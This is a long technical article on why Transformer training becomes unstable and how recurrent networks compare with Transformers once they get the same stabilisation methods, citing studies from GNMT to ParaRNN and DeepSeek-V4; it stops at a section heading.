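One cause of failure is saturation of the softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into proportions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give proportions of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the scores grow tenfold, the first position gets 99.995%, and the slope of its proportion with respect to its own score falls from 0.22 to 0.00005. With a slope this small, the model can barely learn to attend to anything else.

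Dehghani and colleagues met this problem in 2023 when they trained a vision Transformer with 22 billion parameters. Their remedy, query-key normalisation, applies layer normalisation to the queries and keys before comparing them:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{\text{LN}(q_i)\cdot \text{LN}(k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

If the learned scale stays at 1, no score can exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 for queries with 64 entries.

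Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that this failure can occur in small models. They trained small Pre-LN Transformers at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, with warm-up and with the gradient clipped at 1. Without query-key normalisation, the attention scores grew and training diverged at high learning rates, and larger models diverged at lower rates than smaller ones. Query-key normalisation allowed even a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a rate of 0.3.

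Every run in which the largest attention score exceeded 10,000 diverged. Extrapolating from smaller models, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass this value at a learning rate of 0.01, and it diverged when they trained it. They then forced the scores in a 10-million-parameter model to particular sizes. The loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention or feed-forward layers.

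Saturation is probably not the whole explanation, because the scores also grew out of control when Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that treats each score separately. The growth came from longer queries and keys rather than closer alignment between them. Wortsman and colleagues suspect this happens because scores grow with the square of the weights.

Moonshot AI used a different remedy, QK-clip, for Kimi K2, a 2025 model with about a trillion parameters. Unlike ordinary gradient clipping, QK-clip limits attention scores, and it does so without changing the attention formula. If the largest score in an attention head exceeds a threshold during training (100 for Kimi K2), QK-clip shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. For example, a score of 400 falls to 100 when both sets of weights are halved.

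Model size still matters with query-key normalisation. Wortsman and colleagues found that the final loss was still more sensitive to the learning rate in larger models, and that adding layers increased this sensitivity faster than widening the model. The largest models needed a longer warm-up at the highest learning rate.

They also found that gradients could become too small. The signal entering the final normalisation can grow with model size and learning rate, which shrinks the gradient. In their largest models, typical gradients approached $10^{-8}$, the usual value of the constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator. A gradient of exactly that size produces only half the intended step. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ gave the 4.8-billion-parameter model a lower loss at a learning rate of 0.3. DeepSeek later set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-20}$ for the parts of DeepSeek-V4 that it trained with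 Adam.

### Output scores that drift

A language model ends with an output layer that gives every word in its vocabulary a score, $y_i$, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

In some runs, the scores drift far from zero. The PaLM team countered this with z-loss, a penalty of $10^{-4}\log^2 Z$ added to the loss to keep $Z$ close to 1. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the problem in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, where it appeared late in training. Z-loss fixed it, and weight decay also fixed it in their larger models.

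It is odd that drift matters, because adding the same number to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the gradient's effect on the rest of the network. Plain gradient descent wouldn't cause this drift, because the gradients for the output weights add up to zero across the vocabulary. With Adam, the updates no longer add up to zero, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, which differs between common and rare words.

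Chen and colleagues traced the harm to rounding, or quantisation. Most large models do much of their arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Suppose two words have scores of 11 and 10, so the first is 2.7 times as likely. Adding 990 to both gives 1,001 and 1,000, which should leave that ratio unchanged. But between 512 and 1,024, BF16 can represent only every fourth whole number, so both scores round to 1,000 and the words become equally likely.

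To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal for that size. Models that stored and computed the output layer in BF16 failed first, followed by those that stored its weights in 32 bits but computed in BF16. All five runs with the whole output layer in 32 bits stayed stable, although the scores still grew.

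This is good evidence that rounding causes the failure, since the experiment changed the precision directly. Three other changes also kept the rounding error small and prevented the failure: using z-loss, subtracting the average output vector after each step, and training the output layer with plain gradient descent and momentum instead of Adam.

Such failures can come late and with little warning. In one pair of models with 404 million parameters, the losses were nearly identical for most of training, until the model with the higher learning rate steadily worsened and never recovered. If the drift accumulates, long runs are at risk even when the model is small. But Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates and no weight decay in these tests, and they acknowledge that the findings may not fully transfer to spikes in larger models.

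### Spikes in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the 2026 DeepSeek-V4 family, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Its router chooses six of 384 experts, and one more is always active, so the model uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token.

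DeepSeek had notable trouble with loss spikes. Returning to an earlier copy of the model helped only temporarily. The spikes consistently coincided with extremely large values (outliers) in the expert layers, and routing seemed to make these outliers worse.

The first fix, Anticipatory Routing, keeps the latest weight update from affecting the choice of experts. At step $t$, the model processes the text with its current weights, $\theta_t$, but uses expert choices made with older weights, $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$. To avoid loading two sets of weights at once, the system fetches each batch $\Delta t$ steps early, computes the expert choices and stores them until step $t$.

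Using the older routing takes about 20% more time while it is active, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a spike. An automatic detector triggered a short rollback, training continued with the older routing for a while, and then normal routing resumed. If the older routing were active for 5% of a run, it would add about 1% to the total time.

The second fix was used throughout training. The experts use SwiGLU, which multiplies two signals and so can amplify large inputs. DeepSeek clamped one signal to between −10 and 10 and capped the other, the gate, at 10, so their product can't exceed about 100. DeepSeek reports that this effectively eliminated the outliers.

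According to DeepSeek, neither fix made the model worse. But its evidence is mainly that they worked in its own runs, and it says a full theoretical understanding of both "remains an open question for now".

### Several residual streams instead of one

DeepSeek-V4 also changed the residual connection. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single main path with several parallel streams, usually four. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams for one token, a layer computes

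$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here $A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the branch $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the branch's output among the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. With one stream and all three set to 1, this is an ordinary residual connection.

The extra streams let a layer keep some information for much later layers without widening the branches. But the main path now contains a product of the matrices $B_l$, so signals can again grow exponentially with depth. DeepSeek found that training networks with many layers was often unstable with ordinary hyper-connections.

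DeepSeek therefore used manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, in which $B_l$ has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1. Such a matrix can't lengthen a signal, and neither can a product of such matrices. The model constructs this matrix by making all entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. DeepSeek said it aimed to make signals more stable across layers while keeping the model's expressive power.

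A drawback of the constraint is that mixing makes the streams alike, much as attention without residual connections makes positions alike. Suppose there are two streams and each layer replaces 10% of each stream with the other. Streams with values (1, 0) become (0.9, 0.1), so the difference between them shrinks by a fifth. After 50 layers, only about 0.001% of the difference is left.

Models seem to avoid this by hardly mixing their streams. In *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) examined a trained 28-layer model with mHC. The largest entry in each row of $B_l$ was typically between 0.9 and 1, so the matrices had stayed close to the identity, which keeps the streams mostly separate. With unconstrained hyper-connections, gradients exploded in the same model, so the constraint helped, but perhaps mostly by discouraging mixing.

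If so, removing the mixing should do little harm. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, tested this in November by fixing $B_l$ at the identity. In August, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, had also dropped the mixing and given each layer finer control over what it reads from the streams. The table shows average benchmark scores in per cent, which are comparable only within a column because the benchmarks differ:

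| Residual path | 0.75 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues | 15 billion, Zhang and colleagues | 25 billion, Qiu and colleagues | 30 billion, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stream | 46.1 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Four streams, mHC | 46.1 | 55.0 | 54.5 | 62.9 |
| Four streams, no mixing | – | 55.4 | 54.7 | 62.8 |
| Four streams, unconstrained mixing | – | 56.2 | – | – |

The extra streams clearly helped in the three larger models, but constraining how they mix brought no further gain. In the smallest model, mHC did not change the average, and in two others, with about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, it raised the average by only half a point. Liu and colleagues' alternative, which allows more mixing but still limits how much it can stretch a signal, did better than mHC in all three of their models.

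The constraint may also be less protective in practice than in theory. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the normal learning rate. The gradient norm spiked to about 1.9 million with mHC but stayed within bounds in both versions without mixing, including their faster one, SimpleHC.

They traced the first very large values to a feed-forward layer, where a typical input size of 0.29 led to a typical output size of about 23,000. This fits DeepSeek's decision to clamp these layers. The mixing then enlarged these values further, because twenty rounds of rescaling did not always make the rows of $B_l$ add up to 1. In one case they added up to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The gradient can also flow through the calculation of $B_l$ itself, and in one spike this route carried a gradient about nine times as large as the direct one.

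The test was deliberately extreme, so it doesn't show that mHC caused DeepSeek's spikes. In normal training of the 15-billion-parameter models, all versions remained stable. But mHC added about 7% to training time at the largest width tested, compared with 2.4% for SimpleHC.

### Better models or just completed runs?

Most of these fixes keep a training run going. DeepSeek reports that clamping and Anticipatory Routing did not harm performance, but does not claim that they improved it. The constraint in mHC also keeps a run going, but it may lower performance, since unconstrained mixing scored 1.2 points higher at 15 billion parameters. Hyper-connections do improve larger models, but the gain comes from the additional streams and learned gates.

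Qiu and colleagues separate the two effects most clearly. They added a small gate after each normalisation step and changed nothing else. At three times the best learning rate, this cut loss spikes from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps. In a comparison of residual designs that did not raise the learning rate, the gate lowered the final loss of an ordinary Pre-LN model by only 0.002.

Stability can still improve a model indirectly by allowing a higher learning rate. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 156 billion parameters using their previous settings, and again with a learning rate 2.6 times as high and a batch twice as large. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 56.4% to 60.6%. Neither run had a loss spike, so the improvement did not come from preventing one.

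It is unclear how much of this is due to the gates, because Qiu and colleagues had also replaced Adam with Muon for most weights. At twice the best learning rate, the older architecture had 4.3 spikes per 10,000 steps with Adam and 0.2 with Muon, even without the new residual design.

The final model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion parameters, not counting its large lookup tables for short word sequences. It completed training without loss spikes, and without QK-clip or clamped activations. A large model therefore doesn't always need the measures that DeepSeek took, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than ten times as large.

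Nearly all of these fixes date from 2022 or later, when Transformers had already displaced recurrent networks in language modelling. They may have helped Transformers grow larger, but they can't explain that earlier success.

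## Do recurrent networks with the same methods match Transformers?

If the stabilisation methods gave Transformers their lead, recurrent networks should catch up when given the same methods. Recurrent networks caught up in translation in 2018, and by 2025 recurrent language models with up to 7 billion parameters had lower losses than comparable Transformers. But the researchers always changed other things too, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the stabilisation methods explain.

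### What recurrent translators had in 2016

Google's translation system, GNMT, had eight LSTM layers in its encoder and eight in its decoder. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well with up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight, probably because of vanishing and exploding gradients. Residual connections between the layers solved this. The team also clipped the gradient's norm at 5 and repeatedly halved the learning rate late in training.

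GNMT had gates, clipping, residual connections and a falling learning rate a year before the Transformer appeared. It also had attention, which let the decoder use information from every word of the source sentence. It lacked warm-up and layer normalisation, which was published the same year as GNMT. Recurrent networks could have used both, so part of the Transformer's early lead may have come from comparisons with recurrent models that lacked them.

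### RNMT+

Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google, including two of the Transformer's inventors, tested this in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018). They started from GNMT and added techniques that had accompanied newer architectures. The resulting model, RNMT+, normalised the signals inside each LSTM cell, used warm-up, and skipped any update whose gradient was far larger than recent ones, a stricter form of clipping.

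These are the BLEU scores on two standard translation tasks. Transformer Big is the larger of the two original Transformer models and had about as many parameters as RNMT+, roughly 380 million.

| Model | English–French | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| Transformer Base | 39.43 | 27.26 |
| Transformer Big | 40.73 | 27.94 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 |

RNMT+ outperformed the Transformer. However, Chen and colleagues had also given it several attention heads instead of one, made every encoder layer read the sentence in both directions, and added two training techniques. Label smoothing gives the wrong words a small share of the target probability, which reduces overconfidence. Synchronous training combines the gradients from all copies of the model before each update.

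They then removed some of these techniques one at a time from both models, again measuring BLEU on English–French:

| Technique removed | RNMT+ | Transformer Big |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.00 | 40.73 |
| Label smoothing | 40.33 | 40.49 |
| Multiple attention heads | 40.44 | 39.83 |
| Synchronous training | 39.68 | Unstable |
| Layer normalisation | Unstable | Unstable |

Both models needed layer normalisation, so it doesn't favour either architecture. RNMT+ also became unstable when Chen and colleagues removed warm-up but kept synchronous training. They couldn't measure how many points a method adds from a failed run, and they didn't retune the models after each removal. If their effects add up, the other three techniques together account for 2.55 points, more than the 2.05 points by which RNMT+ beat GNMT. The stabilisation methods may have contributed mainly by making synchronous training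 possible.

RNMT+ was also slower to train. It processed 30 sentence pairs per second on each graphics processor, compared with 50 for Transformer Big, even though it needed slightly less arithmetic per sentence. It used 32 processors to finish English–French training in five days, the same time Transformer Big took with 16.

### Changing the recurrence itself

RNMT+ worked on single sentences and could use attention to reach any source word. Much longer sequences are a harder test of recurrence. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) used the Long Range Arena, a benchmark with sequences of up to about 16,000 steps. They built six-layer networks with residual connections and normalisation between the layers, and changed only the recurrent part.

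State-space models, a type of recurrent network derived from equations for continuous signals, did very well on this benchmark and served as the reference point. With ordinary tanh recurrence, the networks matched state-space models on two text tasks but fell far behind on the others. The methods that stabilise a network across layers had not fixed its ability to remember earlier inputs.

Orvieto and colleagues first removed the tanh from the recurrence, leaving the nonlinear functions between the layers. They then made the recurrent matrix diagonal, so that each number in the state depends on its own previous value and the new input, but not on the rest of the state:

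$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + \gamma x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input after multiplication by a weight matrix, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the old value fades, and $\gamma$ scales the input. In their network $\lambda$ is complex, which lets a value oscillate as it fades. They wrote the size of $\lambda$ as $e^{-e^{\nu}}$ and trained $\nu$ instead. This expression is below 1 for any $\nu$, so training can't make the state explode.

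Finally, they normalised the input. Without this step, if the inputs are random with variance 1, the state's variance settles at $1/(1-|\lambda|^2)$, which is about 50 for $\lambda = 0.99$. Starting $\gamma$ at $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$ reduces this variance to 1. The table gives the accuracy after each step on three tasks: classifying images pixel by pixel, evaluating nested lists of operations, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a picture.

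| Recurrence | Images | Lists | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 69.9% | 43.9% | Chance |
| Linear | 72.2% | 50.4% | Chance |
| Linear and diagonal | 86.5% | 58.8% | Chance |
| With $\lambda$ kept below 1 | 87.2% | 59.4% | 93.5% |
| With tuned starting values for $\lambda$ | 88.1% | 59.4% | 94.4% |
| With normalised input | 89.0% | 60.2% | 95.1% |
| S4D, a state-space model | 91.5% | 60.2% | 94.2% |

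The final version, the linear recurrent unit, roughly matched state-space models across the benchmark. Several of the changes are stabilisation methods, careful initialisation and normalisation, newly applied to the path through time. But the biggest gain on images came from making the matrix diagonal, which isn't one of the six methods. Transformers do poorly on most of these tasks but lead in language, so the benchmark is also weak evidence about language performance.

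Linear recurrence can also be computed in parallel across time steps. Two steps in a row give $h_2 = \lambda^2 h_0 + \lambda\gamma x_1 + \gamma x_2$, which has the same form as a single step. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 steps in about ten rounds of what is called a parallel scan. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, used this method to make several recurrent networks up to nine times faster. The scan doesn't work directly for an ordinary LSTM, because the gates depend nonlinearly on the previous output.

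### A problem that remains when gradients are stable

Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, explain why a diagonal matrix helps so much in terms of a difficulty they call the curse of memory. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a small change to one weight alters every update. The effects of earlier updates soon fade in a network with a short memory, but accumulate in one with a long memory.

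For the simple recurrence above, with $\gamma = 1$ and independent random inputs of variance 1, the mean squared sensitivity of the state to $\lambda$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}$$

Taking square roots gives typical sizes:

| $\lambda$ | Approximate memory | Typical state | Typical sensitivity to $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
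| 0.9 | 10 steps | 2.3 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 7.1 | 500 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 22 | 16,000 |

A tenfold increase in memory makes the state about 30 times as sensitive to $\lambda$. The gradient doesn't explode as it passes back through time, because each step multiplies it by $\lambda$, which is below 1. It also shrinks slowly when $\lambda$ is close to 1. With $\lambda = 0.999$, 90% of it is left after 100 steps. But the loss curves so sharply along $\lambda$ that only a tiny learning rate is safe.

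A diagonal matrix concentrates the curvature in a few weights without removing it. Adam can then take small steps for those weights and larger ones for the rest. In a full matrix, nearly every entry affects how long the network remembers, so Adam has to take small steps for almost all of them. Zucchet and Orvieto checked this by training networks to imitate a small linear recurrent network with a long memory. The linear recurrent unit did far better than a network with a full matrix, with a tenth as many parameters. Most of the difference disappeared once they made the full matrix block-diagonal.

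A GRU's update gate controls how much of the old state remains and how much new input enters, so it also works as a kind of input normalisation. In an untrained GRU, the size of the gradient hardly depended on the length of the memory. Layer normalisation also kept the overall gradient under control, but it probably weakened the learning signal for the parts of the state with short memories.

The theory covers linear, diagonal recurrence and only approximates gated networks. If it is broadly right, giving a recurrent network all the Transformer's methods doesn't make it as easy to train as a Transformer. A Transformer avoids this problem because it doesn't pass a state from word to word.

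### xLSTM

The xLSTM, which Hochreiter and others introduced in 2024, adapts the LSTM to large language models. It has two kinds of cell. The sLSTM has to process words one after another, while the mLSTM stores its memory in a matrix and can process a training sequence in parallel.

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared xLSTM models built only from mLSTM cells with Llama 2-style Transformers. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Both architectures had the same training recipe, including warm-up, learning-rate decay and gradient clipping at 0.5. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformers at every compute budget they tested.

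xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less computation on long texts. The computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while for xLSTM it grows in proportion to the length, so at the 8,192 tokens used in most of the runs, the same compute budget can train a larger xLSTM model. When Beck and colleagues picked the best model size for each budget, the xLSTM model was larger than the Transformer, but models of the same size had about the same loss. So xLSTM didn't learn more per parameter, and its advantage should shrink on shorter texts.

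This is the closest of these comparisons to a test with equal methods, but it isn't neutral, because several of xLSTM's developers ran it and took the recipe from their own 7-billion-parameter model. They also measured only the loss, not how well the models answered questions or found information in long texts.

### ParaRNN

The mLSTM can train in parallel because its recurrence is simpler than the original LSTM's. *ParaRNN*, by Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025), introduced a way to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel as well. These networks compute each state from the previous one, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. ParaRNN starts with a guess for every state, rather than computing them in order, and corrects all the guesses together using Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the nonlinear equations.

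The first guess for each state is $f(0, x_t)$, as if there were no past. The error at each step is then $r_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) - h_t$, and the correction $\delta_t$ follows from

$$\delta_t = J_t\,\delta_{t-1} + r_t$$

where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to the previous state. This is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can solve it.

For $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs 1, 0 and 0, the correct states are 0.762, 0.642 and 0.566. Newton's method starts from a guess of 0.762, 0 and 0. One round of corrections gives 0.762, 0.642 and 0.642, and a second gives the correct states. In the worst case, the method needs as many rounds as there are steps, which would make it useless, but three rounds were enough for the networks that Danieli and colleagues trained. The backward pass is already linear, so it needs only one scan.

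This ran up to 665 times as fast as computing the same recurrence step by step, but Transformers were still faster. At 7 billion parameters, a training step took 520 milliseconds for the Transformer, 613 for the GRU variant and 715 for the LSTM variant.

Danieli and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same data. They also included Mamba2, a state-space model with linear recurrence. The table gives perplexity, for which lower is better:

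| Parameters | Transformer | GRU variant | LSTM variant | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

The nonlinear recurrent models performed worse than the Transformer at the smallest size but had overtaken it by 2.9 billion parameters. At 7 billion, their training loss also fell more smoothly than that of the other two models. This suggests that unstable gradients need not make recurrent networks perform worse than Transformers, at least at this size.

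Unlike the LSTM and GRU of the 1990s and 2010s, however, these networks have diagonal recurrent matrices. Danieli and colleagues chose them for speed, because the Jacobians of full matrices would take far too much memory and computation. The only past state each unit receives is its own, and the feed-forward layers combine information across units. Zucchet and Orvieto's results suggest that the diagonal matrices also made the networks easier to train.

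The rest of the model favours the recurrent networks too. Danieli and colleagues replaced attention in a Transformer block with the recurrent cell, then added a short convolution and a gated normalisation layer from Mamba, and a learned scale on the residual connection. The Transformer had none of these additions, so they may explain some or all of the 4% difference in perplexity at 7 billion parameters.

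The largest models were also trained on only 138 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048, compared with 32 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, all four models scored between 23% and 27%, about as well as guessing. Results on other tests were mixed. The GRU variant beat the Transformer by 5 percentage points on a set of science questions, but the Transformer was slightly ahead of both recurrent variants on WinoGrande, which tests the ability to identify what a pronoun refers to.

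Nonlinear recurrence had a clear advantage on some artificial tasks. A single recurrent layer learned to tell perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, while a single layer of attention or Mamba2 did little better than chance. But Mamba2's lower perplexity at every size suggests that this ability isn't very important for predicting ordinary text.

### Recall and hybrid models

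A model can have a good average loss and still be weak at recall. A Transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so it can look up a name from thousands of words ago, while a recurrent network has to fit everything into a fixed-size state. Every architecture scored 100% on ParaRNN's recall test, so the test was too easy to separate them.

Better gradients may not be enough for recurrent networks to match Transformers. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) first trains a Transformer to learn what a compact memory should contain at each point in a text. The recurrent network then learns to produce each memory from the previous one, so gradients never have to cross a long sequence. On artificial tasks, this method beat backpropagation through time in every setting and solved several tasks regardless of sequence length. It did not solve associative recall,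 in which the network has to return the value paired with a given key. The Transformer had to compress its knowledge into a memory the same size as the recurrent network's, so limited memory is a plausible cause. The experiments were small, though, and the language data were simple children's stories.

Other researchers have enlarged the memory or made it more flexible. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network as the memory and updates its weights by gradient descent as it processes the text. With 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the ParaTTT models recalled facts from documents better than Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, another linear recurrent design, and were competitive with Transformers in perplexity. These models are still far smaller than the current leading models.

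Many developers combine recurrence with attention. Chen and colleagues tried this as early as 2018. On English–French translation, a Transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12, slightly above either pure model, while an RNMT+ encoder with a Transformer decoder scored 39.92. Feeding the output of an RNMT+ encoder into further Transformer layers raised the score to 41.67.

*M²RNN* (Mishra et al., 2026) reports that the size of the state limits nonlinear recurrent networks in language modelling, and replaces the vector state with a matrix. In a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that alternates recurrent layers with attention, this design lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 points compared with Gated DeltaNet. Replacing a single recurrent layer in an existing hybrid with this design brought similar gains in accuracy. But both models in the comparison contained attention, so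 the results don't show that recurrence can replace it.

Released models follow the same pattern. AI21's Jamba, from 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, has one for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. Recurrent layers can evidently replace most of the attention layers in a large language model, but these developers found it worthwhile to keep some.

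## What else could explain the lead of Transformers?

Developers of hybrid models keep some attention layers, so attention probably contributes something that stable training alone does not. Transformers process all positions of a training text in parallel, connect distant words directly and keep every earlier word available. Each could help explain their lead. These explanations overlap with stabilisation, because the direct connections also protect the gradient.

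### Parallel training

*Attention Is All You Need* compares types of layer by how much computation they need, how many steps have to run one after another, and how far a signal has to travel between two positions. For a text with $n$ positions, vectors of length $d$ and convolutions that cover $k$ positions at a time, these quantities grow as follows:

| Layer | Computation | Consecutive steps | Longest path |
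|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | $n^2 d$ | Constant | Constant |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional | $k n d^2$ | Constant | $\log_k n$ |

With vectors of length 512, attention needs about a tenth of the computation of a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but about ten times as much for a text of 5,000 tokens. The recurrent layer's bigger handicap is that it has to process tokens in order. A graphics processor (GPU) can make up for this by working on many texts at once, but its memory limits how many long texts it can hold.

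With single sentences, the handicap was modest. RNMT+, the improved recurrent translator of 2018, trained at 60% of the speed of the larger Transformer. Parallelism also can't be the whole reason for the Transformer's early results, because one of its rivals had it too. ConvS2S, a convolutional translator, processes all positions of a training sentence at once. The table gives BLEU scores and training costs in arithmetic operations:

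| Model | English–German | Cost | English–French | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, with reinforcement learning | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer Base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer Big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English–German translation, the base Transformer beat ConvS2S by about two BLEU points with a third of the training compute. On English–French, it scored lower than both ConvS2S and GNMT but used less than a fortieth of their training compute. The larger Transformer beat both systems on this task with about a sixth of their compute.

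### The hardware lottery

Speed can also influence which ideas researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because ordinary processors were poorly suited to multiplying large matrices, even though most of the necessary algorithms existed by the late 1980s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

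Hooker's example of a more recent loser is the capsule network, an image model whose unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Hooker did not compare Transformers with recurrent networks, but others have since extended the argument to them. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes Transformers as "currently winning the hardware lottery", because attention consists of the dense matrix multiplications that GPUs do best. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) adds a feedback loop to the argument, in which an architecture that runs efficiently attracts more investment, better tools and larger experiments. It also concedes that this doesn't prove the alternatives were better.

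The idea is hard to test, since nobody knows how recurrent networks would have fared on different hardware. But people did work on making them faster on GPUs. *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs* (Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2016) described improvements that made them about ten times faster than a simple implementation, and NVIDIA built these into its standard library for neural networks. Even with these improvements, recurrent networks still had to process time steps in order.

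The best evidence for the hardware explanation is ParaRNN, which removed the need to process a sequence one step at a time during training. Danieli and colleagues concluded that slow training had sidelined classic recurrent networks and that this obstacle can be overcome. However, they also simplified the recurrent cells and put them in a modern block, so their models differ from the LSTMs of 2017 in more than training speed.

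If hardware alone explained the lead, recurrent networks would learn as much per arithmetic operation as Transformers but perform fewer operations per day. Comparing the two after the same number of training operations can test this.

### Short paths and the gradient

The Transformer's inventors also chose attention for its short paths, which should make relationships between distant words easier to learn.

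Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks*, worked out what attention does to the gradient. They studied a recurrent network that can also attend to its own earlier states. In the simplest version, the network adds to its current state $h_t$ a weighted average of all states so far:

$$s_t = h_t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_{i,t}\, h_i$$

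Here $\alpha_{i,t}$ is the share of attention that step $t$ gives to step $i$. The gradient can now go straight from step $t$ back to step $i$, multiplied by $\alpha_{i,t}$ instead of a long product of Jacobians.

If the network spreads its attention evenly over a sequence of $T$ steps, each step gets $1/T$ of it. Kerg and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the gradient then shrinks no faster than in proportion to $1/T$. For 1,000 steps, $1/T$ is 0.001, whereas a recurrent path that multiplies the gradient by 0.9 at each step would shrink it to about $10^{-46}$ of its original size.

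Assuming that a trained network spreads its attention evenly over all earlier states is pessimistic, because the network may need only a few of them. Suppose each step attends equally to at most $\kappa$ states, and a signal needs at most $d$ jumps through attention to get from one relevant event to another. The lower limit on the gradient is then proportional to $1/\kappa^d$, however long the sequence is. With ten states and two jumps, this is 0.01. Adding jumps lowers the limit far more than attending to more states does, because each jump divides it by $\kappa$ again.

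The theorems cover recurrent networks with attention, not Transformers, which have no recurrent path. But they show that attention is a remedy for vanishing gradients across time, though it isn't one of the six stabilisation methods. If Transformers learn distant relationships better because of their short paths, better gradient flow is still part of the reason.

The direct evidence that short paths help with language is weaker than one might expect. *Why Self-Attention?* (Tang, Müller and colleagues, 2018) tested translation models on subject–verb agreement, where the subject can be far from the verb. If short paths were decisive, the advantage of Transformers should have grown with distance, but neither Transformers nor convolutional networks beat recurrent networks over long distances. Transformers were clearly better at choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word, which suggests that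 they extract more information about meaning from the source sentence. The agreement test only covered distances within a sentence, so it doesn't rule out a benefit over hundreds of words.

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* offers another test, because its method shortens the gradient's path but the network still has to carry a fixed-size memory from step to step. In a retrieval task, the gradient's size no longer depended on how far back the relevant input was. Networks trained this way needed less data than networks trained by ordinary backpropagation through time when generating images pixel by pixel, but about as much on children's stories read character by character. The paper's explanation is that language depends mostly on nearby context, while a line in an image may continue from a pixel hundreds of steps back. A short gradient path may therefore matter less for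 ordinary text than for such images.

### Access to earlier words

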